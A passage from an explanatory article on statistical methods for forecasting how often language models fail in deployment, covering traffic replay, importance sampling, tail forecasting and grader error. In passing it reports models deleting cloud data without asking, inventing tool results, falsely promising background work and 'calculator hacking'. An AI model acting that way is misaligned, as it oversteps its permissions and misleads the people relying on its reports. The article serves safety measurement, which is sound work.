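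Strata and weights can correct only the prompt mix. Even with a perfect propensity score, an auditor who ran her tests in this environment would get an estimate for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. The prompt-mix errors were small here, probably because the prompts came from the same product less than four months earlier. With an evaluation set written by experts, the prompt mix could easily be a larger problem than the test environment, so both need checking.

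The two factors can also cancel out. If the old prompts double the measured failure rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right for that release but may be badly wrong for the next. Before a release, a developer can check the environment's effect by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the result with its known failure rate.

That comparison can also improve the forecast. If the environment distorts both models' failure rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels in the ratio between them, and the developer can multiply this ratio by the old model's known rate:

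$$\hat r(5.4)=r(5.2)\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.2\to5.2)} .$$

For hate, the simulated rate was 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's production rate of 17.8 by the ratio of the simulated rates gives a new forecast for GPT-5.4 of 17.8 × 25.1/14.3 = 31, which is closer than 25.1 to the actual 39.0. Applied to all nine kinds of failure in the Challenging Prompts table, this correction reduces the median error from about 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold. Assuming that production rates don't change between the two models gives a median error of 1.35-fold. Nine results from one release, calculated in hindsight, are weak evidence, but the correction takes little effort to try.

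OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise compares one simulation with another. It forecasts about 40% more disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.6 than from GPT-5.5, about 40% fewer disallowed mental-health responses, and no other significant change in disallowed content. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with noise, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

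The same card shows why forecasts need a stable method. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Its published harassment forecast was about 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6, yet the direct comparison found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent sixfold drop is therefore probably due to changes in measurement.

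### Replaying the work of coding agents

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, whose tools depend on outside files and services. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. To test whether the result looked real, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one.

The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no help. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when that model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a lower figure of 42%. Forecasts matter most when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, but the original conversation is less useful in those cases.

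A convincing simulation can still give the wrong failure rate, so the more important check is against real use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an unfinished version of GPT-5.6, so the mix of prompts already partly matched the use being predicted.

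### WildChat as a public stand-in

Outside auditors can replay public conversations, since they don't have access to OpenAI's private ones. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, which people shared in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final responses. The resulting estimates differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would do better.

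That is a good result for conversations two to three years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about eleven of the production rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check whether a model meets a limit of, say, 50 failures per 100,000. Replaying WildChat conversations did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the original conversations were with models that predate the behaviour.

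For six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as inventing tool results or falsely promising to work in the background, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so the sample offers few chances to observe a model on a long task with tools.

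Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model was uncertain.

Both studies replayed WildChat without reweighting it. Reweighting it to match current traffic would test subclassification directly, because the estimates could be compared with known production failure rates. OpenAI could treat the WildChat prompts as the evaluation set and a sample of recent prompts as the traffic, then build strata as in the auditor's example.

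If the covariates capture the important differences, the average error should fall from 2.44-fold towards 1.75-fold. It probably wouldn't fall much further, because replays of recent traffic have the same environment errors. If it stayed near 2.44-fold, either the covariates would be missing something that affects failure, or recent traffic would contain kinds of prompt that WildChat lacks. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by repeating the comparison on ordinary short chats alone, which WildChat covers well.

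## Rare failures and sampling with known probabilities

Replay draws conversations at random, so it may miss a rare failure. At GPT-5.4's production rate of 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 responses, a random sample of 10,000 has a 69% chance of containing none. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that replay loses resolution for sufficiently rare events, although OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* notes that simulating more traffic widens its coverage. A developer with access to the logs can also draw risky messages more often than ordinary ones and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

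### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Suppose the log contains N messages. The tester assigns each message i a probability $q_i$, and a random number generator picks messages with those probabilities. The probability can be high for messages that look risky and low for the rest, but never zero. Let A be the set of messages picked, and $y_i=1$ if the response to message i fails. The estimate, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, is

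$$\hat\theta_{HT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in A}\frac{y_i}{q_i}.$$

Each failure enters the sample with probability $q_i$ and, if sampled, counts $1/q_i$ times, so it counts once on average and the estimate is unbiased.

This argument doesn't depend on why the model failed, so it avoids the problem of hidden differences. An unrecorded feature such as hostility can make the weights for an evaluation set wrong, but here the tester chose the sampling probabilities, so they don't need to be estimated. The risk score used to set them can also draw on anything in the log, including the model's response, which can't be used as a covariate.

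Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million messages. Experts grade half of the flagged messages and one in 1,000 of the others.

| Group | Messages | Graded | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 990 | 0 | 0 × 1,000 = 0 |
| **All** | **1,000,000** | **5,990** | **100** | **200** |

The estimate is 200 failures per million messages, or 0.02%. The flagged part is precise, with a standard error of about 14. But 990 clean results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures among the unflagged messages alone. (The auditor's lowest stratum, with no failures in 20 prompts, had the same problem.)

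The experts did most of their grading where it reduced the uncertainty least. If they had graded 1,000 flagged and 4,990 unflagged messages, and again found no failures among the unflagged ones, the upper limit for those would have been about 600. The standard error for the flagged messages would have risen only to 42.

### What a poor risk score costs

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise, but not biased. Suppose the million messages contain 300 failures. The table compares three ways to choose 5,990 messages for grading. The two that use a risk score take 5,000 flagged messages and 990 others, as before.

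| Way of sampling | Failures among flagged messages | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good risk score | 290 of 300 | 300 | 101 |
| No score, simple random sample | – | 300 | 223 |
| Useless risk score | 3 of 300 | 300 | 545 |

The useless score does worse than no score because it sends most of the experts' effort to an arbitrary 1% of the messages. The effective sample size doesn't show this, since it is about 1,010 with either score.

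An unbiased estimate can also be wrong most of the time. With the useless score, about three quarters of samples would miss all 297 unflagged failures and give an estimate near zero, and the rest would give 1,000 or more. The estimates average 300, but the tester sees only one sample. If it contains no unflagged failures, the usual standard error will be far too small. Reporting an upper limit for each group is safer.

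Sampling with known probabilities still has two limits. Conversations that privacy rules exclude have no chance of selection, so the estimate doesn't cover them. The logged responses also come from the current model, so to forecast a new model's failure rate, the developer has to replay the selected messages through the new model, which brings back any errors from the test environment.

### Measuring policy violations at Pinterest

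*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Estimating a language model's failure rate poses the same sampling problem, because policy violations, like model failures, can be rare and costly to label.

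Each item j receives a sampling weight

$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero even if the score is close to zero, so it guarantees overlap by design. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that they can also be selected.

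The chance of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, and a multimodal language model labels the items drawn. In the version that allows an item to be drawn more than once, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of drawing item i and $Y_i=1$ if it violates the policy. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator of 1943, a close relative of Horvitz and Thompson's.

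For three policies, using the risk score yielded 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Precision may improve by less, because a violating item with a low score is rarely drawn but gets a large weight when it is. When Pinterest updates the risk model, the team compares estimates based on the old and new scores. The estimates should agree within sampling error and differ mainly in the width of their intervals.

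Pinterest keeps the violation rates confidential, but the published figures suggest that at least one isn't very low. With 10,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a 5% relative change in one policy's rate from week to week. By the paper's formulas, that takes roughly 900 violating items in each day's sample. Since the risk score raises their share of the sample about elevenfold, violations of this policy probably account for around 0.8% of views or more, which is 40 times the 0.02% in the example above. Measuring a rarer violation with the same relative precision would take many more labels.

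OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for evaluating safety. A sample chosen this way can yield an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if every conversation has a known chance of selection above zero. A tester who keeps only the highest-scoring conversations can use the sample to find failures, but not to estimate how common they are.

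### How many clean results are enough

The unflagged messages in the example raise the question of how many clean results would be reassuring. Kaur derives a formula by comparing two hypotheses, an unacceptable failure rate $p_1$ and an acceptable one $p_0$. Each clean result makes the unacceptable rate a little less plausible. To reduce its odds against the acceptable rate to a fraction τ of what they were, the tester needs

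$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\big[(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\big]}$$

independent prompts without a failure. If $p_0=0$ and τ = 0.05, this is the number at which a model with the unacceptable rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1% by this standard and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. The number is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so ruling out 0.02% takes about 15,000.

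Comparing two models takes more prompts. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate.

These figures assume independent prompts, but a model often succeeds or fails together on prompts written from the same template. If each template produces m prompts whose results have correlation ρ, the sample gives roughly as much information as $n/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent prompts. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 2,995 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. Similar messages from one user cause the same problem in traffic samples, so spreading the sample over many users helps.

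When an evaluation samples several responses to each prompt, the failure rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The card doesn't give enough information to determine the exact number.

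### Rare prompts and rare responses

A model can fail rarely because few prompts make it fail, or because it occasionally gives a bad answer to an ordinary prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x. The failure rate in traffic is the average of p(x) over traffic, so two different models can both have a rate of 1 in 10,000. Model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, while Model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each prompt.

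If a tester draws n prompts at random and samples k responses to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big]}{nk}.$$

For model A the second term is zero, so repeating a prompt adds no information and the tester needs more prompts. For model B the first term is zero, so 100 responses to one prompt are as informative as one response to each of 100 prompts. A risk score based only on the prompt can help find model A's failures but not model B's, because model B is equally likely to fail on every prompt.

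Real models are somewhere in between. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They compared 10,000 randomly sampled answers with the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
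|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column shows that a single answer isn't enough to tell a safe prompt from one that fails occasionally. It doesn't measure how often the models fail, since one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as 5,000.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

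Sampling ten thousand responses per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues estimate p(x) by sampling from a modified model that fails more often. They modify the model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to its internal activity. The vector is the model's average activity on unsafe examples minus its average activity on safe ones.

Let M be the original model, U the unsafe version, and $r_1,\dots,r_k$ the responses sampled from U. With g again standing for the grader's label, the estimate is

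$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_M(r_i\mid x)}{P_U(r_i\mid x)}\,g(x,r_i).$$

This follows the same logic as Horvitz and Thompson's estimator. If U is 1,000 times as likely as M to write a harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. The tester can calculate both probabilities from the models. For example, if 250 of 500 responses from U are failures with an average weight of 1/5,000, the estimate for M is 250/(500 × 5,000), or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from M would most likely have produced no failures.

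The unsafe version, U, must be able to produce every failure that the original, M, can. If M tends to fail in a way that U rarely does, the sample will usually miss those failures and the estimate will usually be too low. To keep U close to M, Angell and colleagues can blend M's word probabilities into U's, or let U write only the beginning of a response and M the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

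The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The tests used fairly small models without extended reasoning, and single questions instead of conversations. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors rarely have.

A prompt's failure probability can change greatly with its wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the paraphrase most likely to elicit one. So even a very precise p(x) for each evaluation prompt doesn't give the failure rate in use, because users may phrase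 the same request differently.

A developer could combine the two kinds of sampling by drawing prompts from traffic with known probabilities $q_i$, estimating $p(x_i)$ for each, and averaging:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in A}\frac{\hat p(x_i)}{q_i}.$$

Angell and colleagues haven't tested their method on real traffic, but they name estimating frequencies for ordinary prompts as a valuable next step.

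*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, also uses a less safe variant of the model. They mix the variant with the original in varying proportions and extrapolate to the original's failure rate. For Qwen 3 4B, this took 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling. A commenter on their post objected that the variant may fail differently from the original. For instance, if the variant tends to use a different insult, mixing it in makes only that insult more common, and the extrapolation misses the insults that the original would use.

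### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer may also want to know how bad the riskiest prompt will be among many more than anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate p(x) for each evaluation prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that the logarithm of the highest probabilities follows a power law. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

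$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-b},$$

where b and c are constants fitted to the data.

For example, suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The exponent of 10 goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n. The forecast for Q(10,000) is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 1 in 460, and for Q(100,000) it is about 1 in 60.

To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and calculated how likely Claude models were to reply with a specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes they tried, their method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

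Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, so their forecasts don't correct for a different mix. Defining harm as a specific sentence is also narrow, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

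They also forecast the chance of at least one failure, which is more useful than the failure rate when a single failure would be catastrophic. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the failure rate is tiny, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the frequency of rare prompts in steps. They find prompts that exceed a mild threshold for bad behaviour, search near them for prompts that exceed a stricter one, and multiply the conditional probabilities. Four steps with a conditional probability of 10% each give an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations and needs only the model's responses. But it generates prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

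### When the grader's mistakes outnumber the failures

All these methods rely on a grader, and a small error rate can matter more than anything else when failures are rare. If the grader catches a share r of real failures and wrongly labels a share f of good responses as failures, the measured rate is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}}=r\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta).$$

In the earlier example, 200 failures per million messages is a rate of 0.02%. A grader that catches every failure but has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would report about 0.12%, six times the true rate. On average, it would wrongly mark about one of the 990 unflagged messages as a failure, and each such mistake would add 1,000 failures per million to the estimate.

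False positives can also accumulate when a tester samples the same prompt many times. If a grader wrongly labels one good answer in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe model sampled 10,000 times per prompt would appear to give at least one harmful answer on 63% of prompts, almost the same as the figure for Qwen2.5 7B. The judge in that experiment probably made fewer mistakes than this, at least on Olmo's answers, since it found a harmful answer from Olmo for only 17.9% of requests.

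If the tester knows r and f, solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Dobi and colleagues describe as an option for their system:

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_{\text{measured}}-f}{r-f}.$$

Here, (0.12% − 0.1%)/(1 − 0.001) recovers the true 0.02%. But the two rates in the subtraction are nearly equal, so a small error in f causes a large relative error in the result. Suppose experts check the grader on 10,000 good responses and find 10 false positives. The 95% interval for f runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected failure rate could be anything from below zero to 0.07%. Reducing the standard error of f to 0.005 percentage points would take about 400,000 checked responses.

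The false-positive rate can also depend on the kind of message. If f is 0.08% on the responses the experts checked but 0.1% in traffic, the corrected rate is 0.04%, twice the true rate. The responses used to check the grader can be as unrepresentative as evaluation prompts, so it is best to draw them at random from the same traffic.

Dobi and colleagues prefer to monitor the two error rates instead of correcting for them. They report that labelling quality and changes in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error.

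It is usually cheaper to have experts recheck the responses the grader labels as failures. In the example, the grader would label about 1,200 out of a million messages as failures, of which 200 are real. If experts recheck a random 300 of the 1,200, they should find about 50 real failures, which gives an estimate of 200 per million with a standard error of about 22.

This corrects for false positives but not for failures the grader misses. To estimate those, experts also have to check some of the 998,800 responses it passed, so the grader's label serves as a risk score. If they check 3,000 of these at random and find no failures, the grader could still have missed about 1,000 failures.
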